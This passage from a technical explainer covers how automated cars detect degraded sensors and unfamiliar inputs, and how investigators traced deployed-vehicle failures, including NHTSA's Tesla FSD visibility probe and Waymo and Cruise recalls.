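The forum adopted the same rules under two international agreements. Countries under the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals. The US, China and Canada voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. An approval granted in Europe therefore doesn't clear a car for American roads. The better-supported starting date is January 2027, which The Korea Herald attributes to an official of the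 responsible UN working party. WAM reported a start roughly one month after adoption.

The US has no comparable federal approval. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights rather than how well software drives. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. States decide whether driverless cars may operate. California, for example, requires permits.

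Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It raised the damage threshold for reporting in June 2025, so companies no longer have to report every minor crash. They still don't have to report how many miles their cars drive or whether a human was supervising, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Zoox, another robotaxi company, had 53 crashes in the IIHS sample, but without its mileage nobody outside the company can calculate its crash rate.

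## Detecting a broken assumption during operation

The safety case for the motorway camera depends on the car recognising when visibility falls below 143 metres. Fog can form after any pre-deployment test, so the car needs software that checks visibility while it drives. Degradation detection recognises when a sensor no longer delivers usable data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection recognises when an input differs from the training data.

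Unfamiliar input and poor visibility are separate problems, and either can occur without the other. If the training data contain plenty of fog, a foggy image is in distribution, even though a car may be almost invisible in it. A horse-drawn carriage in clear air may be out of distribution even though the camera is working perfectly.

### Measuring sensor health

Some faults are easy to check for. Software can test whether frames arrive on time, how many pixels are pure white, whether one patch stays blurred while the scene moves, and how many points each lidar scan returns. For fog, it can measure the contrast between neighbouring parts of the image:

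contrast = (brighter − darker) / (brighter + darker)

In the earlier example, fog raised the brightness of a car from 50 to 167 and that of the road behind it from 150 to 189, which reduced the contrast between them from 0.5 to 0.06.

This check assumes that the scene would have contrast in clear air, but a snow-covered field has little in any weather. The software can instead look for features that should be present, such as lane lines, and record how far ahead it can detect them. This method fails where the paint is worn, and it can overestimate visibility because a white line may be visible at a distance where a dark, unlit car is not.

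The team also has to link the measurement to how well the detector works. It can run a corruption test, plot the share of stopped cars the detector misses against the measured contrast, and set the alarm at the contrast where that share begins to rise. DRIVE-C's health score can't provide this link because it isn't based on detection results.

### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

A classifier gives each of its *K* classes a raw score, *z*₁ to *z*ₖ. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

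*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ))

The simplest out-of-distribution check raises an alarm when the network's highest class probability is low. It relies on the network being less confident about unfamiliar inputs, which ordinary training does not ensure. Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw scores, because its output depends only on the differences between them. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 94%, and so do scores of 10, 7 and 6.

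The energy score keeps the overall size:

*E* = −ln(exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ))

The energy is −4.1 in the first case and −10.1 in the second. With an alarm limit of −7, the software would flag the first input and accept the second. The check assumes that unfamiliar inputs produce low raw scores, but an unfamiliar object that shares a few strong features with a lorry can still produce a high one.

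A third method measures how far the network's internal features lie from those of the training data. If *h* is the list of feature values for the new input, *μ* is their average for one class and *Σ* describes how they normally vary together, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

*D*² = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)

The software computes the new input's distance *D* from the average of each class and uses the smallest. Suppose a class has two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 4, and the input lies 4 units from the average on both. The first feature adds 16 to *D*² and the second adds only 1, because a deviation of 4 is ordinary for the second feature. The method assumes that the features respond to the changes that matter. If augmentation has made the network insensitive to brightness, its features may hardly change as the scene gets dark.

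None of these scores directly measures whether the output is wrong. If a team calculates them separately for each detected object, a car that the detector missed gets no score. A score for the whole image avoids this gap but may barely change when the detector misses one distant car.

Recent results on driving data give reason for caution about using a model's confidence or uncertainty as an alarm. In the case that Priyadershi and Frtunikj reported in 2026, Alpamayo R1's confidence did not indicate that the model had stopped responding to the car ahead. The model's explanation did change, but detecting that change requires a clear version of the same image, which a car in fog does not have. In the 2026 tests of P²-TTA, the adaptation method, uncertainty in the perception outputs did little on its own to recover UniAD's path accuracy. This suggests that such uncertainty is a poor guide to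 path errors, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers used the uncertainty to correct the model, not to raise alarms. Neither result shows what share of degraded scenes an alarm would catch or how often it would be false, so a team would have to measure both on its own recordings.

### Comparing sensors

If two sensors measure the distance to the same car, the software can divide the difference between them by its typical size:

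*d* = |*z*₁ − *z*₂| / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the two distances and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the sensors' typical errors. With errors of 1 metre for a camera and 5 metres for a radar, the typical difference is 5.1 metres. An alarm at *d* = 3 would rarely be false, but the sensors would have to disagree by more than 15 metres to trigger it. A rough second sensor can therefore reveal only large errors in a precise one.

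Comparing two sensors' readings assumes that their errors are independent and that both sensors measured the same object. If both miss a car, both indicate an empty road and the comparison doesn't reveal the error. When the readings differ, the comparison can't show which sensor is wrong.

A system with only cameras can compare overlapping views or successive frames, or check the detected lane width against a map. These comparisons can expose a shifted camera or a dirty lens. They are less useful in fog, which affects every camera at once.

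### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to a model's output, with a guarantee about how often the margin contains the truth. To apply it to distance, a team takes *n* labelled examples that it kept out of training, known as the calibration set, and records the model's error on each. It sorts the errors and picks the one at position

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

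where *α* is the share of misses it will accept. With 99 examples and *α* = 10%, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 4 metres, the system reports a car at an estimated 60 metres as being between 56 and 64 metres away. The true distance will lie within such a range at least 90% of the time.

The guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of errors, provided the data are exchangeable, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one would be equally probable in any order. If there are no ties, the new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

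Fog breaks this condition. If the errors follow a normal distribution and fog triples their spread, the software would still report a 4-metre margin, but that margin would contain the true value only 42% of the time.

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee applies only to average coverage. If 1% of driving takes place in fog, coverage could be 91% in clear air and 10% in fog, and the average would still exceed 90%. A separate calibration set for fog would help if the car can detect fog.

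The same ranking can serve as an alarm. The software gives each new input an OOD score, with higher meaning less familiar, and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

If the software raises an alarm whenever *p* is 5% or less, it will raise false alarms on at most 5% of exchangeable inputs. This doesn't guarantee how many degraded inputs it will catch.

### Why most alarms can be false

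Suppose 1% of driving minutes are degraded, and a detector catches 95% of them while raising false alarms in 5% of the others. This is what happens in 10,000 minutes:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct. A driver would get about three false alarms an hour and might learn to ignore the alarms.

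Catching every degraded minute would raise the share of correct alarms only to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 66%. The share also depends on where the car drives. In a valley where 30% of minutes are foggy, 89% of the original detector's alarms would be correct. A team that tests its detector on equal numbers of foggy and clear scenes will therefore greatly overestimate the share of correct alarms that drivers will experience.

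Averaging the signal over several seconds removes many brief false alarms, but it also delays real alarms. A car at 108 km/h travels 300 metres in ten seconds.

### Warning early enough

At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 metres before braking. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres. The total is 120 metres, so a warning that comes when visibility has fallen to 100 metres is too late. If a stopped car is 100 metres ahead at that moment, the driver will hit it at about 56 km/h.

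If the software needs 2 seconds to confirm the fog, the car travels another 60 metres. If the driver takes 4 seconds to respond, as the register allows, the distance from warning to standstill is 195 metres. A warning half a second before a crash would count as a successful detection in the table above, so a team should also score a degradation detector by the distance remaining when it warns, in addition to its misses and false alarms.

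### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the company then developed a degradation detection system and sent it to existing and new cars in a software update. Full Self-Driving (FSD) therefore depended on this software to detect when the cameras' view was no longer good enough, and on the driver to respond.

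On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD in reduced visibility struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla submitted its crash report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to FSD's degradation detection the next day. The timing suggests the report and the update were connected but doesn't prove it.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and estimates that the investigation covers 2.4 million vehicles. Tesla relied on drivers to select the operational design domain, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), sent to Tesla that November, raised the possibility that drivers did not know they had this responsibility.

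By March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

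Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This does not show that the update would have prevented those three, and the update probably would not have changed the other six. NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. A separate review by NHTSA (2025) is examining delays in Tesla's crash reports and whether any reports are still outstanding.

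On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. In the opening document, the agency extends its concern to both the original and updated versions of the degradation detection system and lists six more incidents for analysis. It also defines the alleged defect more specifically, as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. In 2024, it had defined the defect as a failure to detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility.

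The nine crashes are good evidence that the warnings could fail in ordinary glare, fog and dust. They can't show how often the warnings failed, because investigators selected the crashes as examples of failure. To calculate a rate, we would also need to know how many times FSD encountered such conditions and warned in time.

#### The July 2026 request

In its letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for all material related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company had already submitted. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone.

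The contents of Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar caught situations that cameras missed. That is a guess from the document's title, which doesn't show what Tesla tested or concluded.

Other requests concern the trade-off between false alarms and misses. NHTSA wants the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the failsafe software, along with their alarm thresholds. It also asks how Tesla reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses. Finally, it requests any studies of how safety was affected by a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false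 alarms less annoying, but a driver looking away from the screen may miss a real warning.

#### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla has told NHTSA that it tells drivers in its owner's manual and other material that the car is not autonomous and that they must remain vigilant, according to KSL's *US agency raises concerns about Tesla Full Self-Driving social media posts*. In a July letter, the agency quoted public statements that suggest otherwise, including a Tesla post that Full Self-Driving (FSD) "can drive in whiteout conditions". The agency asked Tesla whether each statement implies more capability than the system has.

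Tesla said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it says eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The claim doesn't cover fog or dust. Elon Musk told Electrek in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed. He maintained that cameras alone were safer than cameras with the radar then available.

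Outsiders can't check most of Tesla's case. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that publishing its answers would help competitors, because the answers describe how FSD works and how Tesla analyses its effectiveness. A later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). The public record therefore consists mainly of the regulator's summaries.

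Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the question about false detections to 23 September. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the agency typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027 in this case. It then either closes the case or pushes for a recall. No recall, closure or public answer to the July letter was known by early December 2026.

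### Responding to an alarm

An alarm improves safety only if the response does. The car can slow down, hand control to the driver, or stop.

**Slowing down** is the mildest response, and it shortens both the reaction distance and the braking distance. The right speed depends on the reaction time. At 60 metres of visibility, the motorway car can drive at up to 86 km/h if its own system brakes after half a second, but only about 69 km/h if it relies on a person who needs 1.5 seconds. Choosing the speed also requires a reasonable estimate of visibility, and a car that brakes sharply in fog may be hit from behind.

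**Handing over** assumes that the driver is attentive, has enough time, and can see better than the system. A driver may cope with glare that blinds a camera, for example by lowering the sun visor, but thick fog hides the road from both. The car also has to check that the driver is paying attention. Tesla does this mainly with a cabin camera, but Digital Trends (2026) reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Low sun can therefore dazzle the road cameras and also lead the driver to put on sunglasses, which can keep the monitoring from activating.

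In its notes for FSD version 15, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims that driver monitoring now works more often when drivers wear hats and sunglasses. Tesla also says the monitoring is less strict in the higher-speed driving profiles, although a faster car gives an inattentive driver less time to take over.

A Tesla hit two police officers' parked patrol car in California on 13 October 2026, seriously injuring both officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody has established that poor visibility played a part. If the driver's account is right, a handover alert would have had to wake him before he could take control.

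If a driverless car can't continue safely even at low speed, it has to stop. To avoid stopping in a traffic lane, it has to find a clear shoulder with its degraded sensors. Popa (2026) reports in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* that, according to the agency, driverless vehicles have driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. Those incidents may not have begun with an alarm, but a car that stops automatically could block an ambulance in the same way.

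How strongly the car should respond depends partly on the share of alarms that are correct. With 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, a response is worthwhile only if its average benefit in a true alarm is more than 5.2 times its average harm in a false one. Slowing slightly could easily meet that test, while an emergency stop on a motorway probably would not. The car can therefore ease off the accelerator at the first sign of fog, alert the driver as the evidence grows, and pull over only when several checks agree or the driver does not respond.

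None of these responses helps if the system doesn't raise an alarm. A safer design always limits the car's speed so that it can stop within the stretch of road its sensors have confirmed is clear. If fog, dirt or a fault shortens that stretch, the car slows down without needing an alarm or having to identify the cause. This still assumes that the system doesn't mistake a foggy patch or an undetected car for empty road, so the team has to test how often it makes that mistake.

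## Investigating failures of deployed vehicles

An alarm warns only of faults that its designers anticipated. When a car fails without an alarm, investigators have to use the recordings to work out which assumption was false. They also have to find out how common the triggering condition is, because a single crash may be a rare event or the first sign of a fault in every car that runs the same software.

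### From a crash to an assumption

The investigation has five steps.

**1. The team reconstructs what each sensor recorded.** It saves the raw sensor data, the software version and the map, aligns the data to one clock, and lists the software's output at each moment, as investigators did after the Tempe crash. It also looks for a recording from outside the car, such as a traffic camera's, because the car's log may contain no trace of an object the software failed to detect.

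**2. Find the stage that failed.** The team replays the recording and corrects the software's output one stage at a time. Suppose a car has hit a parked trailer:

| Corrected by hand | Does the car brake in time? |
|---|---|
| Detection | No |
| Detection and classification | No |
| Detection, classification and prediction | Yes |

In the replay, the car brakes only once the prediction is corrected, so the prediction failed. If the car still hit the trailer with all three corrected, its response would be at fault. A replay is valid only until the corrected car would have moved differently from the real one. After that, the team needs a simulator.

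**3. Stating the assumption that broke.** The assumption should be general enough to apply elsewhere and specific enough to test. "No trailer is parked outside number 12" is too narrow, and "predictions are accurate" is too broad. If the team writes "a trailer with no lorry attached will be treated as stationary", they know what to look for.

The team should search the fleet's logs for every encounter with the condition under investigation, including those that ended safely. If the logs contain 400 encounters with detached trailers and the cars responded wrongly in 12, the failure rate is 3%. Searching by the software's own labels will miss the trailers it failed to recognise, so the team also needs independent records. For other conditions, these might be roadworks permits, school-bus timetables or rain-gauge readings.

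**5. Testing the repair on new cases.** Engineers can easily make a repair that works only for the crash they studied. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is now below 3%, they need about 100 new, independent encounters without a failure. They also have to rerun the old tests, because a repair that stops the car from hitting trailers may also make it brake when the road is empty.

### A pickup, a pole and a pedestrian

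In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo explained in its February 2024 recall filing that its software had predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because the pickup and the tow truck faced different directions. The unstated assumption was probably that a vehicle travels roughly in the direction it faces, though Waymo did not describe it that way.

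The second crash, within a few minutes of the first, suggests that the condition triggered the fault reliably. If the software failed at random in one encounter per thousand, the chance of two failures in a row would be one in a million.

In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a utility pole at low speed while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. According to the recall filing that June, the software had given the pole a low damage score, which underestimated the harm of hitting it. The map also showed no hard edge between the pole and the road. The car had detected the pole but misjudged what kind of object it was. Waymo changed how the software scores poles and added the missing edges to its maps. The failure suggests an unstated assumption that solid objects stand behind a kerb.

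A year later, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars after minor crashes with obstacles in the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. Whether these crashes count as the same fault depends on how broadly the team states the assumption. An assumption about poles would not cover a gate, but one about solid objects within the road's edges would.

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, responded wrongly to a collision in San Francisco. A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her beneath it, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). In its recall filing, Cruise attributed the dragging to software that had classified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to leave the lane.

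Leaving the lane is sensible after many collisions, because a stopped car may be hit from behind. But doing so assumes that nobody is under the car, and apparently nothing checked this before the car moved. Cruise changed the software to keep the car in place after such a collision. The change was never tested on the road, because Cruise did not return to driverless service. According to the California State Assembly, the company has lost its California permits for both driverless testing and deployment.

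### Cars that slowed for floodwater and drove in

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio, Texas. In its mandatory recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and continued. The flood swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026), and nobody was hurt.

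Waymo recalled all 3,791 cars that ran the affected versions of its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. It defined the defect as a car that "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Detection alone was therefore not at fault. But Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank, and its description fits at least three explanations:

- The software underestimated the depth and judged the water passable.
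- It was unsure of the depth, and its rule for uncertain cases was to slow down.
- It judged the water too deep, but gave more weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road.

Engineers could separate these faults by marking the water as certainly impassable and rerunning the decision. If the car now stopped, the fault would lie in how it judged the depth or in its rule for uncertain cases. If it still drove on, the fault would lie in how the software ranked the two dangers. Better depth estimates would fix an error in judging depth but not an error in ranking the dangers.

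Depth is hard to judge because cameras and lidar mostly observe the surface. One possible method uses the map. Still water is level, so the height of the road at the water's edge gives the height of the surface:

depth = height of the road at the water's edge − height of the road's lowest point

If the map gives 20.5 metres at the water's edge and 20.1 metres at the lowest point, the water is 0.4 metres deep. This assumes that the map is accurate to a few centimetres, that the water isn't flowing, and that the flood hasn't washed the road away. The car also has to decide early, because with the motorway car's half-second delay and braking of 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 36 metres to stop from 40 mph.

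Waymo responded within hours by narrowing the operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. All affected cars had this interim remedy the same day, and Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing the final one. On 11 May, NHTSA replied in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo had to submit an amended report describing the remedy. No such report was publicly known by early December 2026.

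The interim remedy assumes that Waymo can tell where water will collect before a car gets there. That assumption failed soon after the update, when a Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). In May the company paused service in Atlanta and four Texas cities.

On 18 November a storm dropped 59 millimetres of rain on central San Francisco, nearly the average for all of November. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced its fleet, but stopped service only after 11 a.m., when cars were already blocking flooded streets. The mayor counted at least five stuck cars, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger waited half an hour before remote staff moved the car into the right-hand lane.

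The reports from San Francisco describe cars that stopped on city streets and stayed there, whereas the recall concerned cars that failed to stop on fast roads, so these were not clear repeats of the San Antonio failure. Stopping is safer for the passenger than driving into deep water, but a stopped car can delay an ambulance during a storm. The San Francisco cars would have passed a test that counted only entering deep water as a failure.

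Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storm (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). Pausing the whole service requires only a forecast of heavy rain, not a prediction of which streets will flood. However, it cancels every trip, including those on dry streets.

### School buses and a fix that did not end the incidents

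Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on while children could still be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives an unusually informative explanation.

Waymo's software had a feature that moved the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The feature had caused no known trouble of this kind before a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

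The filing describes the fault but not the assumption behind it. The older feature probably relied on the predictor never treating a loading bus as trying to move. Nobody had to state this while the old predictor behaved that way. The new predictor may have been more accurate on average, so a test of prediction accuracy alone could have missed the problem. To catch it, the team would have had to rerun the school-bus scenarios with the whole system.

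| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the new release widely |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph, then passes the bus |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report from Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all 3,067 affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
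| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car in Austin passes a loading bus |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces a query into whether the fix was adequate |

The fix kept the software from prioritizing the need to make way over the duty to stay stopped. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations for incidents between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. But the Austin school district told reporters of another citation after Waymo had declared the problem fixed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

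The January case happened for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car that approached a bus from the opposite direction in clear daylight. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

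The November fix could have worked perfectly here without preventing the violation, because the car did not decide to make way for the bus. It stopped, could not interpret the signals with confidence, and acted on a remote agent's wrong answer. The inferred assumption is that a remote agent will judge the scene better than the car does. To test it, Waymo could show agents recorded scenes with known answers, measure how often they are wrong and how long they take, and check what they can see on their screens. It could also require a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, since a needless wait does far less harm than a wrong "No".

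By November 2026, NHTSA was asking whether the recall had solved the problem. Its query covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is strong evidence that the fix did not end the violations, but it doesn't establish that the original fault remains. The later incidents may have other causes, as the one in January appears to. NHTSA intends to determine what caused them.

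Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The 12 citations fell within 51 days, or about seven a month. At that pace, Waymo would have received about 30 more between April and early November, even excluding the summer holidays. Receiving none suggests a real improvement, provided that police and bus cameras were monitoring as often as before and Waymo's cars were meeting as many buses. But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and acts on it, so there may still have been some violations.

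NHTSA is separately investigating a crash on 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. Waymo reported minor injuries.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's third recall in this period concerned cars that drove at speed through roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into pre-planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

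The two groups need different repairs. A company can learn of a planned closure from road authorities and put it on the map before any car arrives. That doesn't help if cones stand where the map shows an open lane, so the car also has to recognise cones and act on them. Waymo said that in the May incidents the software either failed to recognise the zone, which is a failure of classification, or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which is a failure of response.

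Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June. It updated the software to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. It also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, nine days after Waymo began installing the update.

The problem recurred in November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents followed Waymo's earlier corrective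 actions. Waymo confirmed the restriction, pointed out that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and suspended freeway service in its other markets too.

The software prioritized the wrong goal in the school-bus fault and some of the construction incidents, and may have done so in the flood case. A register that lists only what the car must perceive would miss such faults. A team can look for them by taking its driving rules in pairs, such as "make way for buses" and "stay stopped for a school bus", and asking what happens when both apply but require different actions. With twenty rules, there are 190 pairs to check.

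### What public filings cannot show

Outsiders can rarely do the first two steps of an investigation, because recall filings contain no sensor logs. The cause field is blank in all three Waymo filings from December 2025 to July 2026, although the school-bus and construction reports give some reasons elsewhere. Waymo mentions "successful validation" of its school-bus fix but doesn't describe the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether they included new cases.

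The filings also omit how many school buses, flooded roads and construction zones the cars passed without trouble. Seven cars entered a closure in May and three in November, but this doesn't show that the June repair more than halved the risk, because the fleet may have passed fewer closures in November, or far more. Waymo's low overall crash rate doesn't measure this risk either, because most of these incidents involved no crash.

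Companies write these accounts themselves and choose what to include. Waymo did not mention in its flood filing that the water had carried the car away. Cruise left the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA and later paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. An independent investigation with access to the logs can fill such gaps, as the NTSB's did in Tempe. The NTSB's school-bus investigation is still open.

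The assumptions in this table are inferences from the companies' and investigators' accounts.

| Failure | Inferred assumption | Failed stage | Repair | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, 2023 | A vehicle travels the way it faces | Prediction | Software update | None in Waymo's later recalls |
| Utility pole, 2024 | Solid objects stand behind a kerb | Classification | New damage scores and map edges | Unclear; a 2025 recall covered other obstacles |
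| Cruise dragging, 2023 | Nobody is under the car after a side impact | Classification of the collision, then response | Stay stopped | Unknown; Cruise never resumed driverless service |
| Floodwater, 2026 | Slowing down is enough on a fast road | Response, or judgement of depth | Weather and map restrictions; final remedy not public | Yes, in Atlanta; cars later got stuck in San Francisco |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The predictor never treats a loading bus as one that wants to move | Prediction, then response | Staying stopped outranks making way | Violations continued; NHTSA is examining why |
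| School bus, January 2026 | Remote staff read the signals correctly | Remote assistance | No specific repair made public | Waymo reports no citations since March |
| Construction zones, 2026 | The map or the signs will reveal every closure, and no other hazard matters more | Classification and response | Better recognition, new priorities, lower speed | Yes, in November 2026 |
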